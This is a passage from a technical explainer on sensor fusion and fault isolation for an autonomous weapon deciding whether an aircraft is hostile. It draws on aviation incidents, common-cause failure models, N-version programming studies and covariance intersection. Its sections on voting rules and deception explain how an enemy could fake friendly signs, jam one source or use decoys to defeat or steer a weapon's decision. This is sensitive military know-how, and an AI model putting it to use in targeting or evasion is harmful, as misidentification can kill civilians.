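For three readings of one range, n is 3, m is 1 and H is a column of ones. A simple V subtracts each reading from the one before it, which gives p = (y1 − y2, y2 − y3). Each source then leaves its own pattern:

| Faulty source | Parity vector for an error of b metres |
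|---|---|
| Range 1 | (b, 0) |
| Range 2 | (−b, b) |
| Range 3 | (0, −b) |

Readings of 1,000, 1,004 and 1,060 metres give p = (−4, −56). This is close to the pattern for an error of 56 metres in range 3, so the software drops that reading and averages the others to get 1,002 metres.

Suppose the aircraft is at 1,000 metres, but two sensors share an error and the readings are 1,060, 1,062 and 1,000. The parity vector is (−2, 62), which matches an error of −62 metres in range 3. The software rejects the only correct reading and reports 1,061 metres.

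A better threshold would not help, because errors of +60 metres in ranges 1 and 2 produce the same parity vector as an error of −60 metres in range 3. The two sets of errors differ by 60 metres in every reading, and V removes any error common to all three readings. For the same reason, the parity vector is zero if all three readings are 60 metres too high.

Ray and colleagues deliberately caused this failure on a 5-megawatt research reactor at MIT. The reactor had four sensors for power and four for coolant flow, but only two for the temperature difference across the cooling loop, so a computer model calculated a third value for that difference from other measurements. The system raised almost no false alarms over several months, and when a flow sensor really failed, the software isolated it immediately. The team then added the same slow drift to both temperature sensors. The software rejected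 the model's value, which was the correct one, and only an inspection of all the readings revealed the shared fault.

### How many measurements isolation takes

A single fault generally needs n − m to be at least 1 for detection and at least 2 for isolation. When n − m is 1, p has only one component, so every fault moves it along the same line and its direction can't identify the faulty sensor. For example, a GPS receiver solves for three coordinates and its own clock error, so m is 4. The US National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives the minimum as five satellites to detect a large error and six to identify the faulty satellite, provided their positions in the sky are suitable. A different kind of sensor can replace one of these satellites. In a briefing by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2009), a barometric altimeter does this for both detection and identification.

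Having enough spare measurements (n − m) is necessary but not sufficient to isolate a fault. According to *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems* (Gustafsson, 2005), each fault must also push the parity vector in a different direction. The weapon beside the airfield has ten measurements of an aircraft's position: three each from the radar and the ship's track, and two from each camera. With three unknowns, n − m is 7, but only the radar and the ship measure range, so a radar range 60 metres too long produces the same parity vector as a ship's range 60 metres too short. The cameras can help if the ship views the aircraft from the side, because an error in the ship's ranging then shifts its track sideways as seen from the weapon.

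Noise can also make the software identify the wrong source as faulty. Gustafsson's method scales the parity vector so that noise is equal in all directions, then picks the fault whose direction is closest to the vector's. Suppose three range readings each have 5 metres of noise and the alarm threshold is at the 99% level. A fault of 15 metres raises the alarm about a third of the time, and the software picks the wrong source in about one in eight of those alarms. A fault of 30 metres nearly always raises the alarm, and the software picks the wrong source about 1% of the time. These figures apply only when a single source is faulty. When two sources share an error, the software is no more likely to pick correctly if the error is larger.

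### The Airbus that rejected its working sensor

On 5 November 2014, two faulty sensors outvoted a working one on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German accident investigator, describes the flight. The aircraft had three vanes that measured its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air. About eight minutes after take-off from Bilbao, in air at −35 °C, vanes 1 and 2 froze near 4.5°. Their readings were correct at that moment, so the three vanes still agreed.

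The flight computers compared each vane with the mean of all three and rejected any that differed by more than a threshold. As long as vanes 1 and 2 passed, the computers used only those two for further calculations. The aircraft's stall protection pushes the nose down when the angle of attack exceeds a limit. That limit falls as speed rises, and it had dropped to 4.2°, below the frozen readings.

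When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection lowered the nose. The co-pilot pulled the stick back as far as three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the descent began, a check meant to remove a faulty vane led the computers to reject vane 3, the only one that worked. The rejection did not start the descent, because the computers were already using only the two frozen vanes.

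Comparing each vane with the mean made the system more likely to reject the working vane. If two frozen vanes read 4.5° and the true angle is 1.5°, the mean is 3.5°. The working vane is 2° from the mean and each frozen one only 1°, so the working vane crosses the threshold first.

The commander took over and levelled the aircraft at about 27,000 feet, but had to keep pulling the stick back. Technicians on the ground examined the three readings and suspected that vanes 1 and 2 had frozen. The crew had already switched off the data unit for vane 3, but that had no effect. Nearly an hour after the descent, they switched off the unit for vane 2. This put the flight controls in a mode without the protection, and the aircraft again flew level without anyone pulling the stick back.

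Checking each vane's own history could have exposed the fault without a vote. The flight recorder showed constant values from vanes 1 and 2 for more than six minutes before the descent, while the aircraft climbed and turned. Two vanes had failed together on this family of aircraft before. In 2008 an A320 with two frozen vanes crashed near Perpignan, France, during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew did not know the vanes were blocked.

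### When the sensors are unlike

The A321 had three copies of one instrument, but a weapon's sources measure different things. A camera cannot vote on range, and IFF cannot vote on speed. For an aircraft that gives no IFF reply, the airfield weapon's five sources provide these votes:

| Question | Sources with an answer | What they can do about one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing | Radar, both cameras, ship's track | Detect and isolate |
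| Range | Radar, ship's track | Detect |
| Closing speed | Radar, ship's track | Detect |
| Identity | Visible-light camera, ship's label | Detect |

The weapon has four votes on the aircraft's bearing but only two on whether it is an enemy. If the camera's image matches an airliner and the ship's label is "hostile", those two votes are tied. Another infrared camera that measures only direction would not break the tie, because it would add a vote only on bearing.

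A valid encrypted IFF reply would add a third vote on identity, but only in favour of a friend. The lack of a reply says little about whether an aircraft is hostile, because civilian aircraft also lack the key. If the radar can recognise aircraft by their signatures, it could add another vote. The two existing votes may not be independent. If the ship's label came from a similar camera on another platform, both cameras could make the same mistake about the aircraft's type.

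### Physical models as extra voters

Analytical redundancy can supply some missing votes by using known relations between measurements to calculate what a sensor should read. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, included such relations in the parity method, along with relations between measurements at different times. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, call the predicted value a synthetic measurement and, as an example, predict a vehicle's speed from its previous speed and its acceleration.

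A radar allows a similar check because it measures range and closing speed separately:

r = current range − previous range + closing speed × time between looks

If an aircraft at 20,000 metres closes at 250 metres a second, the next range after one second should be 19,750 metres and r should be zero. If the radar instead reads 19,810 metres, r is 60. If the extra 60 metres remains in later readings, r returns to zero one second later, because the error is in both ranges and cancels. This check therefore shows the error only once, when the range jumps.

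The software can instead start from an earlier range and subtract the distance covered since then. The 60-metre error then stays visible, but errors in the speed accumulate, so an error of 1 metre a second becomes 60 metres after a minute. Either way, the range and the speed come from one radar, so a clock or antenna fault could affect both.

A camera can also supply a range if the system knows the aircraft's wingspan. An aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan that spans half a thousandth of a radian in the camera's view is 20 kilometres away. This vote depends on identifying the aircraft correctly. If the software uses the label "fighter" to calculate a range and then treats a matching radar range as support for "fighter", it is using part of the same evidence twice.

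A physical check is only as reliable as the model it uses. Lou and colleagues point out that methods for highlighting faults also highlight errors in the model, so a healthy sensor can look faulty. They propose ranking the physical relations by how much they depend on uncertain quantities and using the most reliable ones. For example, the link between range and closing speed holds for any aircraft, while a limit on how fast a certain type can climb depends on its load, its engines and whether the aircraft has been labelled correctly.

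With a good model, a calculated value can be nearly as useful as another sensor. In *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues compared two ways of checking an aircraft's altitude sensor during a gentle climb. One used a second altitude sensor, and the other calculated the altitude change from airspeed and climb angle.

| Check on the altitude sensor | Chance of detecting a fault | Chance of a false alarm |
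|---|---|---|
| Second altitude sensor | 99.95% | 2.7% |
| Calculation from airspeed and climb angle | 99.77% | 2.0% |

These results come from calculations, not flight tests, and they assume that the model is accurate. The false-alarm rates are per sample, so at 20 samples a second the pair of like sensors would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. Neither arrangement identifies which sensor is faulty.

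Boeing's 737 MAX uses physical checks on its two angle-of-attack vanes. According to Military Aerospace's *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust*, software monitors test whether the vanes respond as they should when the aircraft pitches up at take-off and as it accelerates. The software can isolate a vane that fails these tests without a third vane to break the tie. FlightGlobal reports that Europe's aviation regulator found no formal requirement for a third sensor and accepted the design, while acknowledging that the speed-trim system might lose some functions.

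An engineer quoted in Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) is confident that the new monitors would have caught every vane failure in several million flight records. This is strong evidence about known kinds of failure, but it comes from the manufacturer and doesn't include a false-alarm rate. The checks also rely on the pilots flying a familiar manoeuvre, but a weapon observes someone else's aircraft, whose pilot may be trying to look unusual.

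### Holding fire and continuing

Detecting a fault takes fewer sources than isolating it, and detection still works for some errors where isolation fails. If three sources give ranges of 1,060, 1,062 and 1,000 metres and the first two are wrong, a weapon that holds fire after any large disagreement makes the right choice without identifying the bad sources, while one that isolates a fault and continues will reject the correct reading and use the wrong range.

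How often isolation goes wrong depends on how common shared errors are. Suppose each of three sources has a fault of its own in 1% of engagements, and any given pair shares an error in 0.1%. When one source disagrees with two that agree, the odds are 10 to 1 that the odd one out is wrong. In 1 case out of 11 the majority is wrong, so continuing is the better choice only if a wrong shot is less than ten times as harmful as a missed opportunity. (These figures are invented, and shared error rates are hard to measure.)

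Airbus's response to the A321 incident used the same asymmetry. In December 2014 it told crews facing this problem to switch off two of the three air-data units, which turns off the stall protection. Pilots then flew the aircraft themselves, without having to work out which vanes had frozen. A later US Department of Transportation rule required operators to replace certain vanes and test others.

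The argument for holding fire is weaker when holding fire is dangerous, and an interceptor already in flight cannot wait. A weapon that holds fire at every disagreement will also do so more often as sensors are added. At the invented rates above, it would give up about 3% of its engagements if it had three sources and about 6% if it had five. Isolating the faulty sensor makes better use of the extra sensors, because one bad source among five still leaves four.

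A sensible rule can therefore depend on how many sources a question has. If one of four sources on bearing disagrees with the rest, the weapon can drop it and still have three, enough to isolate another fault. If one of three disagrees, dropping it leaves two, which can detect the next fault but not isolate it. When a question has only two sources, as with identity in the table above, any real contradiction is a reason to hold fire. Missile-warning systems apply a similar principle when they require two kinds of sensor to agree.

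### Majority, unanimity and veto

When sources vote on a target's identity, designers also have to choose how much agreement a shot needs. A majority rule requires most sources to indicate "hostile", and a unanimity rule requires all of them to. A veto rule blocks the shot if any source indicates "friend". Unanimity and veto give the same result when every source must answer "friend" or "hostile", but if a source is allowed to give no answer, its silence blocks the shot under unanimity and not under veto.

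Suppose three independent sources observe an aircraft. For a friendly aircraft, each source indicates "friend" 70% of the time, "hostile" 10% and nothing 20%. For an enemy, the rates for "friend" and "hostile" are swapped. The last column assumes that the enemy can make one source indicate "friend".

| Rule for firing | Fires at a friend | Fires at an enemy | Fires at an enemy that fakes one friendly sign |
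|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: at least two "hostile" | 2.8% | 78% | 49% |
| Unanimity: three "hostile" | 0.1% | 34% | 0% |
| Veto: at least one "hostile", no "friend" | 1.9% | 72% | 0% |
| Majority with veto: at least two "hostile", no "friend" | 0.7% | 64% | 0% |

Adding a veto to the majority rule cuts shots at friends by three-quarters and shots at enemies by less than a fifth. The main objection, shown in the last column, is that an enemy who can make one sensor indicate a friend can prevent the weapon from firing at all. The enemy might do this by copying an airliner's transponder code or flying an aircraft that looks like a civilian one.

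A unanimity rule is even easier to defeat, because jamming one source so that it returns no result stops every shot. Under the plain veto rule, jamming does not stop the weapon from firing, but it can remove a friend's protection. If one of the three sources is blind, the weapon fires at 5% of friends instead of 1.9%. A weapon that relies on a veto therefore has to check that its sources could detect a friend if one were there.

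The majority rule limits what an enemy gains by faking one source, but it is more vulnerable than a veto to an enemy who fakes two. If two sources wrongly classify a friendly aircraft as hostile, they outvote a third that classifies it correctly, and the weapon fires. An enemy who can fake a majority can thus choose the weapon's target. Under a veto, the same deception fails as long as the third source works, but an enemy can stop the weapon from firing by making the sources disagree.

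One compromise is to give a veto only to signs that are hard to fake, such as a valid encrypted IFF reply. This protects friendly military forces but not airliners, which lack the encryption key. The signs that an aircraft is an airliner are an ordinary transponder code, a visible shape and a normal route, and an enemy can copy all of them. Removing the veto from those signs would stop an enemy from exploiting them, but it would also remove a protection that civilians depend on.

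Another compromise is to let weaker signs delay the shot while the weapon takes another look or asks an operator. This works if there is time and the new evidence is independent of the old. Otherwise the choice depends on how serious each mistake would be. For a drone that searches for vehicles, losing a target to a false friendly sign is usually tolerable, so the case for a broad veto is strong. If the weapon is a ship's last defence against a missile, the same veto could lead to the loss of the ship.

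## How sensors can be wrong together and still agree

A veto protects a friendly aircraft only if at least one source identifies it correctly. If every source makes the same mistake, no voting rule helps. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several sources wrong at the same time. The nuclear industry has led the work on such failures since a US reactor safety study in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*.

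### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put a number on shared causes is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each source's failures come from causes that disable all the sources at once, and that the rest are independent. If each source fails with probability q, two sources fail together with probability

βq + [(1 − β)q]²

Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 uses. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail, they fail together about 51 times in a million, and shared causes account for 50 of those.

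Adding a third source of the same kind barely changes the rate of joint failure, which stays at about 50 in a million, because in the model a shared cause disables all three. Halving β halves that rate. The model is crude, since fog may blind two cameras and leave the radar working, but it shows why extra copies of a sensor soon stop helping.

β is hard to determine. To show with 95% confidence that two sources fail together no more than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million uses without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software with very low failure rates. Engineers therefore often use expert judgement rather than measurement, scoring a design against a checklist covering matters such as separation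 and maintenance, then converting the score into a β.

Shared errors also weaken the alarm from the earlier example, in which 100 of 100,000 engagements had a corrupted picture. The check caught 90% of those and raised a false alarm in 1% of the rest. Now suppose that all the sources share the error in half of the corrupted pictures, so there is no disagreement to detect.

| | Corrupted picture | Sound picture | Chance that the picture is corrupted |
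|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| No alarm | 55 | 98,901 | 1 in 1,800 |

The check now catches 45% of corrupted pictures. If it raises no alarm, the risk that the picture is corrupted only roughly halves, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,800, whereas before it fell to a tenth.

### Shared weather, clocks and alignment

Fog scatters visible light, and dense fog scatters infrared almost as strongly because its droplets are about as large as the infrared wavelengths. One bank of fog can blind both of the weapon's cameras. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which a dark object keeps 2% of its contrast with the sky. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, so only 0.04% remains at twice that range. If visibility is 10 kilometres, the visible-light camera cannot detect an aircraft 20 kilometres away.

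When fog hides an aircraft from two cameras, their blank images seem to confirm each other. If the software assumes clear air, where each blank image counts 20 to 1 against a radar track, and treats the cameras as independent, it counts the pair as 400 to 1 against the track. It would then delete the track of a real aircraft. If each camera detects only 5% of aircraft in the fog, the two blank images together should count only about 1.1 to 1 against the track.

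Sensors can also share alignment errors. The weapon uses its own heading to convert each sensor's bearing into a position on the map. If its heading reference is wrong by half a degree, the radar and both cameras all give a position 175 metres to one side of an aircraft 20 kilometres away. Their bearings match, so only the ship's track differs, and a majority vote would reject it. A slow clock in the weapon similarly shifts the position along the aircraft's path.

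A shared heading error may not spoil the weapon's aim, because a missile that starts from the same wrong heading can still fly towards the aircraft. The error is dangerous when the software compares its target picture with outside data. It can make an airliner appear to be outside its published route, or lead the software to attach the ship's "hostile" label to the wrong aircraft.

Comparing two sensors can expose an error in a position or pointing reference only if the sensors don't share that reference. *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues, 2006) describes a ground radar that sends its tracks to an interceptor with an infrared seeker. Errors in the interceptor's position and pointing shift all the seeker's tracks by about the same amount. The offset shows up against the radar's tracks because the radar is on the ground and doesn't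 use the interceptor's references. If both sensors were on the interceptor and used its references, both sets of tracks would have the same offset, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Where redundancy fails in vehicles

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on cameras, lidar and radar in self-driving vehicles and sorts their faults by origin into five categories.

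| Category | Example | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A laser that loses power with age | The health of each sensor |
| Environmental | Fog, glare or ghost echoes | The health of each sensor |
| Calibration | A mounting that vibration has shifted | Consistency between sensors |
| Software | Frozen or late images | Time stamps and the order of images |
| Synergistic | A cracked lens that lets in condensation | No specific check |

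They argue that redundancy can fail for three of these categories of fault. Software faults corrupt or delay data before fusion. Calibration faults shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally. In a synergistic fault, two or more causes interact, and the result can look like ordinary clutter, so fusion may accept it as a real object.

Possenti and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat isolated environmental faults as independent, as when sunlight blinds a camera but the radar still measures distance. Whether this holds depends on which sensors are compared, since fog can blind two cameras at once. They also suggest comparing sensors to check calibration. This reveals a loose camera mounting but not a heading error that every sensor shares.

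They based their conclusions about redundancy on reasoning about mechanisms rather than on failure counts, and they derived the synergistic faults by combining single faults on paper. They also released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded driving data. The software could help measure how often fusion accepts a shared error, but it processes each sensor's data separately, so the user would have to schedule matching faults across sensors. Its severity levels do not yet correspond to measurements of damaged sensors.

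### Independently written programs that fail together

If two sensors use the same tracking or classification code, one bug can make both wrong. One possible remedy is to have separate teams write each sensor's code, a method called N-version programming. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written this way fail independently. The programs read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor, a task close to an autonomous weapon's.

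Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a trusted reference program.

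Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, only 127 such cases would be expected, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from both universities shared some of them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers in borderline cases when the computer works with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. People tend to make such errors in difficult geometry. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to clean up.

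Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

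Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because programs can fail on the same input through different faults, as many of theirs did. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had also rejected independence. The reply settles the narrow question of independence, but not how much a stricter process would reduce joint failures, because nobody had run a controlled comparison.

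Majority voting among three programs still reduced failures, from an average of about 700 in the million cases for a single program to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed in about one case. In the beta-factor model, a drop from 700 to 40 corresponds to a β between 5% and 6%.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They asked 23 models to write a version in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake, in which the programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

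Changing the model family or the language did not remove the problem. Among pairs of programs from different coding tools where both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same cases. Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and the shared specification among the possible reasons for the overlap.

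### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors share no habits or teachers. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this by the difficulty of the inputs. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programs that fail on input x. If two programs come at random from that population, the chance that both fail on a random input is

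average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is what independence predicts. The variance is the excess, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Two sensors are wrong together more often than their individual error rates suggest if they find the same targets hard to identify. Suppose 1% of aircraft are hard to identify because they are flying straight at the weapon through haze. Two cameras each get 10% of those wrong and make no other mistakes, so each is wrong about one aircraft in 1,000. If their errors on the hard aircraft are independent, both are wrong about 1% of them. That is 100 joint errors per million aircraft, compared with one if all aircraft were equally hard and each camera still got one in 1,000 wrong.

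Adding sources makes a majority vote more accurate on easy aircraft but less accurate on those that most sources get wrong. If each source independently has a 60% chance of misidentifying an aircraft, the majority is wrong 65% of the time with three sources and 68% with five.

The best protection is a second source that tends to fail on different cases. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends the theory, shows that deliberately different development methods reduce joint failures. With two methods, the excess of joint failures over the rate expected under independence is a covariance rather than a variance, so it can be negative. For example, if the camera errs only on aircraft in haze and the radar only on aircraft low over the sea, and no aircraft is in both conditions, the two are never wrong together, whereas independent sensors with the same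 error rates sometimes would be.

Fusion software can also model a hidden condition that distorts several measurements together. Maurer and colleagues simulated the task of telling a cone, which stood for a warhead, from a cylinder by features of their radar echoes. All the features changed with the radar's viewing angle, so a misleading angle could distort several at once. A classifier that estimated the angle along with the object's type did better than one that treated the features as independent. The best version used four features and was right 99.9% of the time, though on clean simulated data. For a weapon, viewing angle, haze and distance are similar hidden conditions.

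### Shared training data, shared assumptions and deception

Two classifiers trained on the same set of aircraft share its gaps. If a new business jet is missing from the set, the visible-light and infrared classifiers may both pick the closest type in it, which could be a military one. If the people who labelled the set misidentified an aircraft, both classifiers learned the same error. Buying the cameras from different companies would not fix either problem.

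Assumptions can also be mistaken for evidence. Suppose the weapon and the ship both start from an intelligence estimate that 95% of aircraft in the area are hostile, or odds of 19 to 1. Neither has observed anything useful about a particular aircraft. The ship reports a 95% probability that it is hostile, and the weapon treats this as new evidence and multiplies the ship's odds by its own. The result is 361 to 1, or 99.7%, with no contribution from any sensor. If the ship had sent only what its sensors added to the estimate, the weapon would have stayed at 95%.

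Unlike these causes, a deceiver chooses which false result the sensors report, whereas fog usually leaves them with no result. A decoy that imitates an aircraft in several ways can make a radar and a camera report the same false type, so their agreement looks like strong evidence. This is harder than fooling one sensor, because the false signs must match in place, time and motion. But the enemy only has to affect the sources used for one question, such as the target's identity, and the airfield weapon has only two sources for identity if there is no IFF reply.

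For the same reason, a β estimated from peacetime operation is unreliable in combat. Unlike weather, an enemy can respond to the weapon's design, and one who learns which sensors must agree has a reason to interfere with exactly those.

### Circular reporting

Agreement is also misleading in circular reporting, when a weapon's own data come back to it from another platform. Suppose a weapon sends its radar track of an aircraft to a ship whose radar cannot detect the aircraft. The ship adds the track to its own picture and broadcasts that picture. The weapon then receives a report of an aircraft exactly where its own track had placed it.

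If the weapon fuses the returned track as independent evidence, its stated uncertainty falls by a factor of the square root of two, from 100 metres to 71. After the same data has been counted four times, including the original, the stated uncertainty is 50 metres, but the real error has not changed. If the track was 150 metres from the aircraft, the error goes from 1.5 to three times the stated uncertainty. A conflict test detects no disagreement because the two tracks match.

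The effect on identity is worse, because each time the system counts a reading, it multiplies the odds of a label. Suppose 90% of aircraft in the area are friendly, and a reading favours "hostile" by 4 to 1. If the system counts the reading once, the chance that the aircraft is hostile is 31%. If it counts the same reading four times, the evidence favours "hostile" by 256 to 1 and the chance rises to 97%, high enough to become a reason to fire.

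In practice a loop is often only partial, which makes it harder to notice. Suppose the ship's radar does detect the aircraft, also with an uncertainty of 100 metres, and the ship averages its own measurement with the weapon's track. The weapon then fuses this average with its own track, which the average already includes.

| | Correct fusion | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the weapon's data | 1/2 | 2/3 |
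| Stated uncertainty | 71 m | 58 m |
| Real error if the weapon's track is 150 m off and the ship's measurement is exact | 75 m | 100 m |

The loop also halves the disagreement that the weapon can detect. The weapon's track and the ship's measurement are 150 metres apart, but the weapon receives only their average, which is 75 metres from its own track.

Double counting can happen even if data never return to their sender. If the weapon sends its track to a ship and an aircraft, and both pass it to a second weapon, that second weapon receives what seem to be confirmations from two platforms.

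Networks can avoid counting a measurement more than once by sharing raw measurements, each labeled with the sensor that made it. The US Navy network that Bath and colleagues describe shares measurements and runs the same association and filtering software on every platform. But if this software pairs a measurement with the wrong aircraft, it will tend to make the same mistake on every ship. A match between two ships' pictures therefore confirms that the data arrived, but not that the pictures are right.

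### Covariance intersection

Many platforms receive finished tracks with no record of their origin. For such tracks, fusion software can use covariance intersection, the cautious rule mentioned earlier. For position estimates x1 and x2 with covariance matrices P1 and P2, the rule is

P⁻¹ = w·P1⁻¹ + (1 − w)·P2⁻¹

x = P·[w·P1⁻¹·x1 + (1 − w)·P2⁻¹·x2]

The inverse of a covariance matrix measures how much information a track contains. Ordinary fusion of independent tracks adds the two amounts. Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average, and the software chooses the weight, between 0 and 1, that minimises the combined uncertainty. If both inputs are the same track with an uncertainty of 100 metres, the result still has an uncertainty of 100 metres, however often the track goes round the loop.

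Covariance intersection loses precision when the tracks really are independent. Combining two independent measurements of the same quantity, each with an error of 100 metres, should reduce the error to 71 metres, but covariance intersection leaves it at 100. It does better when the tracks are accurate in different directions, for example when the weapon measures range well and the ship, which sees the aircraft from the side, is accurate across the weapon's line of sight.

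| | Uncertainty in range | Uncertainty across |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon's track | 20 m | 100 m |
| Ship's track | 100 m | 20 m |
| Fusion as independent tracks | 20 m | 20 m |
| Covariance intersection | 28 m | 28 m |

The combined position is much better than either track alone, though its uncertainty is about 40% larger than if the system had known the tracks were independent. A sensible compromise is to use ordinary fusion for the weapon's own measurements, whose independence its designers can test, and covariance intersection for tracks from elsewhere. The equivalent of covariance intersection for labels is a weighted average of the log odds, so two reports with 4-to-1 odds still give 4 to 1 when combined.

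Covariance intersection keeps repeated data from creating false confidence, but its estimate is cautious only if the uncertainty given for each track is correct. It does not detect or correct errors in the data. If a track has a stated uncertainty of 20 metres and an unknown shift of 175 metres, the method does not remove the shift.

### Looking for an error that every source shares

If the sources agree on a wrong answer, the evidence against it must come from outside their current reports. It could come from a sensor that relies on different physics. A radar can still detect an aircraft when fog blocks the view of both cameras, and an infrared camera can expose a decoy that imitates only a radar echo. Adding such a sensor doesn't protect against errors that enter after the measurement, such as a wrong heading or a bug in the fusion code. There may also be no such sensor for checking a target's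 identity, which few sensors can judge.

Built-in tests compare a sensor's output with a known input. A radar can feed an artificial echo with a known delay into its receiver, and an infrared camera can view a plate of known temperature. These tests reveal a dead receiver or a frozen image even if another sensor has failed in the same way. They cover only the parts of the system that the test input passes through, so they can't detect fog, ice on the antenna cover or decoys.

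Checking the sensors against an outside reference can reveal more of the errors they share. If a surveyed tower appears half a degree from its true bearing in the radar and both cameras, the weapon's estimate of its own heading is probably wrong. But a nearby tower gives no information about fog ten kilometres away. A friendly aircraft that reports its position can serve as a reference at longer range, but if it and the weapon both rely on satellite navigation, the check will miss interference that shifts both positions equally.

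Records of where data came from can expose circular reports. They can also show that three bearings depend on one heading reference, so the software can count them as one vote on anything the heading affects, but they do not show whether that reference is wrong. They cover only the dependencies that someone thought to record. Two classifiers may have separate entries even though they were trained on the same images, and two sources with nothing in common can still fail on the same difficult aircraft.

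Where records are missing, agreement that is too close can be a warning. Two independent tracks, each with an uncertainty of 100 metres, will be within 5 metres of each other in one coordinate only about 3% of the time. The chance of this happening in three out of three independent comparisons is about 1 in 45,000, so tracks that agree this closely each time probably share data. A partial loop produces a weaker signal. A shared heading error produces none, because each sensor still adds its own noise to the common shift.

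Checking whether reported motion is physically possible doesn't require a second source, so it can expose a shared fault like the frozen A321 vanes. Software can check whether a target's speed, turns and climb are possible for the type of aircraft that the sources report. This catches impossible combinations, such as an airliner in a 9 g turn. It misses errors when the reported motion is possible, as with a constant shift of 175 metres or a decoy that really flies at 250 metres a second.

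## When a neural network does the fusing

The conflict tests described so far need two results to compare, such as two positions or two labels, but a neural network that fuses sensor data often produces only one. It learns from labelled examples to turn all its inputs into a single list of objects, and the list doesn't show which sensors supported each object.

The point at which a neural network merges its sensor inputs determines what is left to compare. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes early, mid-level and late fusion. Early fusion joins raw data or simple features, for example by adding radar readings to a camera image as an extra colour channel. In mid-level fusion, each sensor has its own encoder, a part of the network that turns the sensor's data into features, which are long lists of numbers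 that describe things like edges and shapes. The network then merges these features. Late fusion keeps each sensor's data separate until close to the output and often combines finished predictions.

Suppose the camera image looks like an airliner and the radar signature looks like a bomber. A late-fusion design can output "airliner, 90%" for the camera and "bomber, 90%" for the radar, so the usual conflict measures apply. An early-fusion design might output only "airliner, 55%". It might output the same for a hazy view of a real airliner, so the conflict can't be detected from that number.

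Designers accept the loss of separate answers from each sensor because merging features lets the sensors complement each other in detail. Most recent camera-radar networks use mid-level fusion, according to Zhou and colleagues. A network labeled "late fusion" may not give separate answers either. The only one in their study merges features after the encoders and produces a single output.

### A failed camera can be worse than no camera

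*UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when one input to a fusion network fails. The networks label every point in a lidar scan of a street with its type and, for things like cars and people, the individual object it belongs to. They are scored from 0 to 100 on how well they find objects and how accurately they outline them.

| Network | Version without a camera | Lidar and working camera | Same fusion network, camera removed |
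|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

Without the camera, all four fusion networks scored lower than their lidar-only versions, although their training had included missing images. The three older designs scored 4.2 to 5.0 points lower, and UP-Fuse, the researchers' own design, scored 1.2 points lower.

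Darkness had a similar effect. When the networks were trained on daytime scenes and tested on night scenes, the older designs scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below their lidar-only versions, because they kept using dark images that contained little information. Mohan (2026) reports in *Perception Beyond the Visible* that leading networks lose 5 to 16 points when sensors fail or are misaligned.

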